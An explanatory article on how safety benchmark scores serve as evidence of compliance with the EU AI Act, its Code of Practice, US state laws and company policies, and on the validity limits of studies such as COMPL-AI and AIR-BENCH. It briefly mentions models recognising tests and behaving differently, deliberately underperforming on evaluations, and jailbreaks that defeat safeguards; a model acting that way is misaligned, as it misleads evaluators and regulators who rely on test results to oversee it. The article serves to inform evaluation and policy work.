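# Safety benchmarks as evidence of compliance with AI law and company policy

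## What it means to show compliance with a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures harmful behaviour or dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most safety benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers publish the scores in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards released with a new model, and cite these scores to show that they follow their own rules. Governments have also begun to cite benchmarks in legislation, official guidance and approval procedures. A score cited in this way serves as compliance evidence, which is material offered to show that a developer has met a stated rule. How much the score proves depends on the steps that connect it to the rule.

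### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has items, a scoring rule, a grader and a reported score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government bodies that test AI, defines an item as an individual question or problem. In a safety benchmark, an item might be a request for help making a pipe bomb. The scoring rule defines which replies count as failures, often through a rubric that lists criteria for each grade. The grader applies the rule and may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or a second language model ("LLM-as-a-judge"). The reported score summarizes the results as a figure such as the refusal rate (the share of test requests that the model declines) or the attack success rate (the share of adversarial prompts that produce a prohibited output).

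Testers also have to decide whether they are measuring capability, which is what a model can do when someone makes it try, or propensity, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. The choice changes how they treat a refusal. Someone measuring the upper limit of a model's knowledge of explosives rewrites the prompts until the model stops refusing, because each refusal hides the ability being tested. If the test is whether the model follows a rule against giving explosives advice, the tester counts the refusals and doesn't try to get around them.

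The terms "evaluation" and "red-teaming" are not used consistently. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of evaluation practice, found "evaluation" used for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of systemic risk. NAAIMES classifies refusal tests as red-teaming even when they run automatically. Here, red-teaming means an open-ended search, by people or programs, for ways to make a system fail. A red-teamer who meets a refusal rephrases the request, spreads it over several messages or switches language. Because there is no fixed list of items, two teams seldom produce comparable figures, but one successful attack is enough to show that a failure can happen. At an October 2024 workshop described in Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice*, practitioners recommended combining early benchmarking to find gaps with frequent red-teaming to find weaknesses that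 standard tests miss.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on non-public information. Their auditor would read governance records and interview staff, and benchmark results would be one of many pieces of evidence. They consider model tests insufficient on their own, partly because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released.

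Incident monitoring records what goes wrong once people use a system. It can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, whereas a benchmark covers only the items its makers chose in advance. However, some of the evidence from monitoring arrives only after the harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the research, lists capability evaluations and incident reporting as separate practices and recommends layering several approaches, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

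### Three kinds of policy

"Compliance" means something different for each kind of policy a developer may have to meet. A law is imposed from outside the company and is usually written in general terms. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models. No benchmark measures "systemic risk" directly, so someone has to decide which tests are relevant to it.

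A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Under such a policy, a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge requires the developer to act, for example by adding safeguards before release. The score itself is not a violation, so the evidence of compliance is mostly what the developer did in response.

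A usage policy lists prohibited uses and outputs. Benchmarks fit this kind of policy most closely, because the items request something on the list and the grader checks whether the model supplied it. The kinds of policy can overlap. For example, providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act, and the code commits them to adopt a safety framework. A company's own framework then becomes part of its case that it complies with the law.

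### From a clause to a claim

Showing that a product complies with a policy takes several steps. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes most of them, using a scheme adapted from political science. Researchers start with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments to measure what they have defined, and apply the instruments to get measurements. To show compliance, they must also use the measurements to support a claim about the product that people use. The following example illustrates all the steps with an invented clause and invented figures.

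| Link in the chain | The clause at that point |
|---|---|
| Policy clause | "The assistant must not give instructions for building weapons." |
| Measurable requirement | No reply contains a material, quantity or assembly step that would help someone make a firearm, an explosive or a chemical weapon |
| Test items | 500 prompts in English, each asking for such help in a single message |
| Score | 495 refusals, a refusal rate of 99% |
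| Claim | "Our assistant complies with the clause." |

**From clause to requirement.** The definition in the table leaves out pathogens and malicious software, which whoever wrote the clause may well have had in mind. It may also be too wide, since it would cover a chemistry teacher's explanation of why fertiliser can explode, which names a material. Wallach and colleagues work through a comparable case, text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, adopt a general definition, and narrow it to linguistic patterns that an annotator can count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. A colleague might then object that these patterns miss common slurs. Wallach and colleagues recommend settling the definition separately from building the test, because policymakers, users and the people affected can debate a definition, but few of them can debate scoring code.

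The clause covers every request for weapons help that anyone will ever send, but the 500 prompts are only a sample. Wallach and colleagues stress that whether a result generalises, and to what, depends on the choice of population and the sampling method. Results on blunt, single-message English prompts give no information about how the model handles a request in Swahili, or one that a user disguises as fiction and spreads over twenty turns. If the set contains no harmless questions, a model that refuses to discuss chemistry at all gets a perfect score. The test items may also have appeared in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, and the model may then have learned to refuse these prompts in particular.

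**From items to score.** A grading program that looks for the words "I can't help with that" will count a reply as a refusal even if it opens with those words and then gives the requested instructions. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes this type of fault as slippage between levels, where the annotation procedure misses part of the definition. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

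Even if the grader made no errors, the 99% needs interpretation. The clause is an absolute prohibition, so if the five replies that were not refusals contained what the prompts requested, the test recorded five breaches. Presenting 99% as compliance assumes a pass mark that the clause does not contain. Even zero failures would not prove compliance. If the 500 prompts were independent random draws from real requests, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 6,000 harmful replies per million such requests.

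The testers probably queried one version of a model directly. The public uses a product that includes the developer's standing instructions and perhaps a web search tool and an output filter, and the developer keeps changing all of these. The product may be safer or less safe than the model alone. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a full audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes it harder to apply the score to the product. NAAIMES notes that behaviour may shift when the input contains cues of a test, and that output that doesn't mention a test does not rule out evaluation awareness.

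Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures, and external validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) ties both to the claim that the result is used to support. In its example, counting a model's harmful replies to high-stakes medical questions is a measurement, reading the count as a sign of the model's safety in medicine is an evaluation, and declaring the model ready for deployment is a claim. The wider the conceptual gap between what the testers measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence they need.

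### The case for benchmarks

Red teams and auditors face many of the same difficulties. A red team has to decide what counts as a weapon, and an auditor has to choose which version of the product to examine. A published benchmark records such decisions in files that other people can read and dispute, which is a considerable advantage when the purpose is to convince a sceptic.

Because the items stay fixed, a developer can run them on every new version and see whether an update has made the model more likely to explain explosives. A regulator can run them on ten companies' models for little more than it costs to run them on one. NAAIMES lists scalability and consistency as the main advantages of automated tests. However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure everywhere is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. A prompt format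 that suits one model, for instance, may work badly for another. But without some shared procedure, there would be very little to compare.

Benchmarks also let outsiders check a developer's claim. A customer or journalist with ordinary paid access to a model can rerun a public benchmark without seeing company records. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST says that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective but are potentially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Outsiders can keep some test items private to guard against models having learned the answers beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a programme in 2026 to test models on data they have not seen, starting with only models that handle both images and text.

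The rest of the case consists of two arguments, one about policy adherence and one about harm mitigation. The first is that a usage policy is a promise about outputs, and a benchmark tests that promise by prompting the model for prohibited outputs under known conditions. On this argument, a low failure rate is direct evidence that the developer keeps the promise, at least under those conditions, whereas a written assurance from the company is not. The second argument is that each failed item shows the developer a particular fault. If most of the failures involve firearms, engineers can retrain the model or add a filter for that subject, then rerun the items to confirm the repair before anyone outside the company encounters the fault. Either argument can hold without the other, since a developer may fully follow a policy that prohibits the wrong things, and a benchmark that proves nothing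 about compliance can still expose a fault worth fixing.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that European regulators should use safety benchmarks to help decide which AI models carry systemic risk. He wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it gives his own opinion, not the Commission's position. The AI Act bases this classification largely on a model's general capabilities. Vanschoren objects that high capability does not equal high risk, and that a model well short of the frontier may still assist a cyberattack. General scores often do not directly measure this behaviour, but safety benchmarks test for it. He argues that because these benchmarks demonstrate harmful tendencies instead of inferring them from general ability, they give regulators a concrete basis for action and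 developers a target for mitigation. He would let either high capability or demonstrated harmful tendencies count towards the classification, and reserve the most expensive tests for the models most likely to need them. As a sign that fixed tests already find real faults, he notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

Vanschoren's argument is persuasive for his purpose of deciding which models deserve closer supervision. A regulator making that decision can act as soon as a test produces harmful replies. A developer who wants to prove compliance has to rely on the absence of harmful replies, and how much that absence shows depends on the test items, the grader and how closely the test matches the deployed product. Some of Vanschoren's examples also measure capability rather than tendency. For loss of control, he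 cites the length of task that a model can complete unaided, but a regulator must still infer the harm from that measure. He acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature, cover few of the relevant risks and encourage gaming, and he calls red-teaming and monitoring after release indispensable.

### Three questions for any claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reduces the problem to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they actually test, and do the two match? The brief applies these questions to claims about capability, but presents the method as suitable for claims about risk too. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. According to the brief, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions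 in biology, physics and chemistry. The same score gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and hardly any to a claim about general reasoning.

The same questions apply to the weapons clause. The test supports the claim "This version of the model refused 495 of 500 direct English requests for weapon-building help." The broader claim "The assistant refuses requests for weapon-building help" would also need tests on the product itself, using other languages, longer conversations and disguised requests. "The assistant complies with the clause" would need all of that plus an agreed interpretation of "weapon" and an agreed number of tolerable failures, which no test can supply. For critical uses such as healthcare, the brief recommends that developers state before deployment which capability claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are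 valid evidence for them.

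## What laws and official codes accept as evidence

Under the EU AI Act, regulators can use benchmarks to help decide which models need extra rules, and developers can include benchmark results in their evidence that they followed those rules. The main American state laws concentrate on making developers publish how they test and what they found. Neither the EU nor these states require a model to reach a set score on a named safety benchmark, but China's standard for generative AI does set pass marks.

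### Deciding which models carry systemic risk

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators evaluate these capabilities with technical tools that include benchmarks. Unless its developer can show otherwise, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which is the only threshold in the article.

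The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria include the size of the model and its training data, the number of users, and the results of benchmarks and other capability evaluations. The annex gives a figure for reach (10,000 registered business users in the EU) but none for benchmark scores.

The Commission can add benchmarks to Article 51 as the technology changes. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read the Act, these benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. A test that only ranks models would not meet that description. If the Commission added a benchmark, the score would determine which developers have extra duties, but would not show whether they had met them. The benchmarks in Article 51 test capability,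 so Vanschoren's proposal to the JRC to also count demonstrated harmful tendencies would add a different kind of test.

A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties benefits from a low score here. It could get one by prompting the model poorly or withholding software tools that users will later have. Regulators therefore need to know both the score and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

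### The duties to test

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The article does not specify a protocol or an acceptable result. A developer that ran every available benchmark, found that its model could help someone release a pathogen, and then released the model without safeguards would have done the testing but failed in its duty to reduce the risk.

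Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15, in the European Commission's text, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must work with measurement bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks for these properties, but this does not oblige developers to use a particular benchmark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. A relevant test for a hiring tool might therefore measure how often its rankings change when an applicant reformats a CV, and a regulator would learn very little about that from a refusal rate.

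Article 9 of the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. But each developer chooses its own threshold and has to defend it as appropriate. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

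### How a developer can show compliance

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. If a product conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, regulators must presume that it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Article 40, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, applies this presumption to both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

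A harmonised standard could contain a benchmark. For example, a future standard for hiring software could specify a dataset, a test procedure and a maximum error rate. Passing that test would help a developer earn the presumption of conformity, provided that the developer also met the standard's other requirements. A benchmark that a university or company publishes on its own has no such status, however many developers use it. The standards are also late, and the Digital Omnibus gives this delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

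Article 55 allows developers of general-purpose models to rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues led work on its safety and security chapter. Under Article 56, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office and a board of national representatives assess whether a code covers the relevant duties, and the Commission may approve it for use throughout the EU.

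The European Commission (2025) tells developers that they can rely on the safety chapter of the Code of Practice to comply with the duties for models with systemic risk. However, the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer can therefore cite its adherence as evidence, but the Commission may still find that it broke the law. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers who do not sign may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. They must then convince the Commission that those methods are adequate.

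A benchmark score can be part of the evidence on any of these routes. A score alone does not create a presumption of conformity, because the law grants that presumption for meeting a standard. It is also not enough to follow the Code, which also requires risk analysis, safeguards, security and incident reporting.

### What the Code requires of an evaluation

Signatories must evaluate four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists benchmarks as one suitable method, alongside red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. But it also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, so fixed benchmarks alone would not meet the Code's requirements.

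In the full assessment that precedes a model's release, evaluations must meet three tests of scientific rigour:

- **Internal validity.** The result must be as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer might show this with a large sample, repeated runs under different prompts, and precautions to keep test items out of the training data.
- **External validity.** The result must be a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A developer might document how the test environment differs from real use.
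- **Reproducibility.** Other people must be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer might arrange an independent reproduction or give the AI Office the materials.

These are examples of evidence, and the Code sets no minimum sample size or error rate. RAND, a research institute, published more detailed suggestions two months before the final Code. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation.

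The Code does not list construct validity as a separate requirement, so a test could meet the three it does list and still measure something other than the risk in question. For example, a quiz on virology facts may not measure whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to write scenarios for each risk and choose methods appropriate to it, but developers decide for themselves whether a test represents the scenario. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that widely used benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the Act targets.

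The rules on elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, are more demanding. Testers must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and must give it the tools it is likely to have in use. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. If the scenario involves an experienced hacker with automated software, putting a set of questions to a plain chatbot is not enough.

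Developers must also test their safeguards to the extent that their case for release depends on them. The tests must include attempts to defeat the safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them) or retraining to remove them. A model's refusal rate on direct harmful requests would therefore not be enough.

The people running these evaluations need relevant expertise, computing power and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions. One applies if the developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

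That decision depends on thresholds that the developer sets. The developer must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, which limits the developer's discretion. But two developers could still test equally dangerous models, apply different thresholds and both conclude that release was acceptable.

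The developer then sends the AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results, the scoring method and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples can reveal a badly broken test, but they will often miss a less frequent fault. If an automated grader misjudged 5% of replies, five random samples would include a misjudged reply only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can request more samples, and careful reviewers should usually do so.

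### When lower scores reduce a developer's duties

Under one part of the Code, benchmark scores can directly affect a developer's obligations. To treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model for a particular risk, a signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks measure dangerous capability, so a lower score is better. The signatory must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no change in the model that would materially increase the risk.

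Suppose a company's previous model solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark and its smaller successor solves 35%. If the other conditions hold, the company does not need an outside evaluator to assess the new model's cyber risk. It also does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model to monitor that risk after release. It cannot use the hacking scores to claim the same exemptions for biological weapons risk.

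This is a sensible use of benchmarks, because comparing two models on the same test requires fewer assumptions than declaring one of them safe. But the comparison is only as good as the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer also benefits from low scores on the new model, so those scores are good evidence only if it made a real effort to bring out the model's abilities.

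### A prohibition that depends on working safeguards

The European Union's Digital Omnibus also bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems whose developers have not taken reasonable and adequate precautions against such output when it is foreseeable and reproducible. According to the regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

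Of the EU rules discussed here, this one is closest to what a safety benchmark measures. A developer could attempt a fixed set of prohibited image requests, including common ways around the filters, and report how many succeed. The recitals do not define "sufficiently", so there is no agreed attack success rate below which a system is lawful. The developer also has to correct misuse that people observe or report after release, and no pre-release test can show that the developer will do so.

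Generating child sexual abuse material is a crime even if the purpose is to test a filter. According to the recitals, however, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to assess compliance, where national law provides a defence for such work.

### How the Commission can check the evidence

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. These powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

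Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

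The AI Office can challenge a developer's benchmark results by rerunning a test with better prompts, examining the grader, or trying attacks that the developer left out. It therefore does not have to accept a good score as conclusive, and a developer can defend its score more easily if it has kept its test materials.

### Disclosure and certification in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does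 not require an independent audit or specify any benchmark.

SB 53 can nevertheless make a company's own pass mark enforceable. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about following it. If a framework promises extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60% on a virology test, the developer could break the law by releasing a model that scored 70% and lacks those safeguards, even though the state chose neither the test nor the number. The developer could avoid this by changing its framework beforehand, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

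New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 made it similar to California's SB 53, and both require developers to publish frameworks and reports on new models. Under the New York act, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, it lets developers choose the tests and thresholds.

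In its spring 2025 version, SB 813, a California bill from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could then have used its model's certification as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The value of a benchmark would have depended on whether a certifier accepted it and how strict that certifier was. A mandatory audit, by contrast, would check a developer's evidence without necessarily protecting the developer from lawsuits.

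### Evidence in federal procurement

The US government also sets requirements for the AI it buys. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, issued guidance on carrying out the order.

The guidance relies mostly on documents. Vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, a model or system card (or similar documentation), resources for users and a way for users to report problems. Agencies that want more detail can ask about training, system-level instructions and the vendor's own evaluations for bias, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (a trained model's numerical values). A benchmark of political bias could support a vendor's case, but the guidance does not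 require one or set a maximum bias score, so each agency has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

| Rule | Role of testing | Is a benchmark or pass mark named? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Helps to identify models with systemic risk | No benchmark; training computation above 10^25 operations creates a presumption | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model evaluation and adversarial testing are mandatory | No | AI Office |
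| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Developers test high-risk systems and declare their accuracy | No benchmark; developers set thresholds in advance | Developers, outside assessors for some systems, and national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Supports decisions about whether risk is acceptable | No fixed score; developers set risk tiers and may compare a model with a reference model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office |
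| EU ban on abusive intimate imagery | Can show whether safeguards work | No | National authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Developers disclose assessments and results | No; developers set thresholds in their frameworks | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers disclose assessments and results | No; developers set thresholds in their frameworks | State oversight office and Attorney General |
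| California SB 813 (spring 2025 bill) | Would support certification | No; certifiers would apply their own standards | Private certifiers designated by the Attorney General |
| US guidance on "unbiased AI" | Vendor evaluations can support a bid | No | The agency buying the model |

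## Studies that map benchmarks onto legal requirements

Because the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice do not name any benchmarks, anyone who offers a score as evidence has to argue that the test measures something the rules require. Several research groups have tried to make that argument systematically, some by looking for a test to match each requirement in the legal text and others by checking which requirements existing tests cover.

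### From the AI Act to a set of tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the AI Act into tests for language models. They started with the six ethical principles in Recital 27, such as transparency and privacy. For each principle, they gathered the related articles, rewrote them as technical requirements and chose published benchmarks to measure each one. They covered duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and labelled each requirement so that developers could find the ones that apply to them.

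Some of the tests follow the law closely. Article 50 requires developers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. The matching test gives the model 74 yes-or-no scenarios, some deliberately misleading, in which it has to deny being human.

Other translations need more assumptions. Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness. COMPL-AI measures this partly by repeating questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with spelling mistakes, dialect or new wording. It measures harmful content by running models' replies through a program that detects toxic language. Such a program could easily fail to flag politely worded instructions for poisoning someone.

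For several requirements, Guldimann and colleagues had no test, could not run the one they had, or got results that revealed very little:

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No test | They read this principle as applying to whole systems and their users, not to the underlying model |
| Corrigibility (whether people can correct or reverse an outcome) | No test | It has no clear technical definition, and it depends on the rest of the product |
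| Explainability | No test | No adequate tool exists for explaining a language model's output |
| Suitable training data | Test not run | Outsiders could not get the models' training data |
| Traceability of generated text | Every model scored 0 | No model came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text |
| Protection of personal data | Every model scored 1 | The test could not detect memorised personal data in any model |
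| Respect for copyright | Almost every model scored close to 1 | The test checks only for certain popular books |
| Interpretability | Partial measurement | The tests check only whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |

Corrigibility may not belong on the list, because Article 7 mentions it as one factor in deciding which uses of AI to classify as high-risk, not as a duty on developers.

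The researchers tested 12 models, and newer ones have long since overtaken them all. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84 out of 1, and Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B had the lowest, 0.72. Scores for robustness and safety ranged from 0.40 to 0.83. No model scored above 0.68 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

The overall score is a simple average of the scores on five principles, because the Act does not rank its requirements. A test that fails to detect problems raises this average as much as good behaviour would. Every model scored at least 0.99 on privacy and data governance, one of the five principles, but the researchers themselves call those tests largely ineffective. Without that principle, GPT-4 Turbo's average falls to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's to 0.66.

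Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models fully complied with the Act, although its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Their main reason was that developers had disclosed too little about training and training data, and no benchmark score could make up for that. They also say they cannot convert their scores into statements about compliance until official standards exist. A developer could therefore use COMPL-AI to find weaknesses, but an overall score of 0.84 has no legal meaning.

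### Refusals as a measure of compliance

For *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) also started from written rules, but extracted only the kinds of risk the rules mention. They used eight government regulations from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They sorted the risks into four levels, from four broad groups down to 314 specific categories such as decisions about creditworthiness.

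The broadest of three earlier safety benchmarks covered 71% of the 45 third-level risk categories, and the narrowest covered 26%. None of the three covered automated decision-making, a concern that appears in EU, US and Chinese rules.

Language models then drafted prompts for all 314 categories, and human experts revised them. The team added versions that use uncommon dialects or claim that an authority endorsed the request, because these changes can get past a model's safety training. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts.

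GPT-4o graded the replies with separate instructions for each category. A refusal scored 1, an ambiguous reply 0.5 and a helpful answer 0, even if the answer came with a warning. GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Among the 22 models tested in 2024, refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Zeng and colleagues also matched 11 categories of requests to uses the AI Act treats as unacceptable or high-risk. The Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of those requests on average. All the models did poorly at refusing to give advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. The researchers concluded that no model's refusals fully aligned with the Act.

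However, the Act does not generally require models to refuse such requests. It prohibits some uses of AI but allows high-risk uses if the developer meets duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. One AIR-Bench prompt tells the model that it is a bank's assistant, describes a customer's finances and asks it to decide on a $50,000 loan. A model fails the item if it makes the decision, although a bank could lawfully offer a product that does so. Even a refusal rate of 100% would not show that the developer had met the Act's duties for high-risk uses. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal and that their test treats the model as if it were the whole system.

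Refusal rates are a better fit for company usage policies. The Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of requests in most of the 31 categories that the researchers matched to Anthropic's policy, but less than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields. The low rate could reflect a real gap between the policy and the models' behavior, but a policy that allowed medical advice with a professional's review would not require a refusal.

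The researchers also compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Average refusal rates in the categories covered by OpenAI's policy fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. OpenAI had removed its rule on military uses in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues think the newer versions' low refusal rates for military requests reflect this change. But one of those versions dates from November 2023, before the policy changed. Military uses are also only one of about 30 categories, so they could account for at most about three percentage points of the overall fall. The benchmark detected a large change in the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the policy change caused it.

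### What the most common benchmarks leave out

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) classified 194,955 questions from six existing benchmarks by the risks each question could help to measure. Their categories were 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code of Practice, including skill at cyberattacks and a tendency to discriminate.

There were too many questions for a team to read, so a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled them. A question could receive several labels or none. Five researchers had first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and Gemini's labels agreed well with theirs, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

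The most common label by far was a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact. The paper's headline figure is that 61.6% of the benchmarks' relevant questions concern hallucination. This is an average that weights the six benchmarks equally, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. The paper's counts match the figure exactly when each percentage is calculated over all of a benchmark's questions, rather than only the relevant ones. Across the whole corpus, about 54% of questions received the hallucination label.

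Most of these questions come from MMLU, whose factual exam questions the classifier counted as tests of hallucination because a model might answer them incorrectly. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses a lack of knowledge with making things up. Other labels have similar problems. Most of the questions labelled "multimodal" only describe a picture or diagram in text.

The counts for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, also look doubtful. The classifier labelled 1,852 of them as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. According to the paper, this suggests that the exam was designed with future risks in mind. A simpler explanation is that the classifier gave both labels to the same ordinary questions.

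These labels affect the paper's estimates for the Code's four main risks. According to the researchers, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure is high because the researchers count hallucination and bias as part of manipulation. Of the 3,396 questions in the weapons figure, only 17 received the label for knowledge of these weapons. More than half of the rest are the doubtful questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

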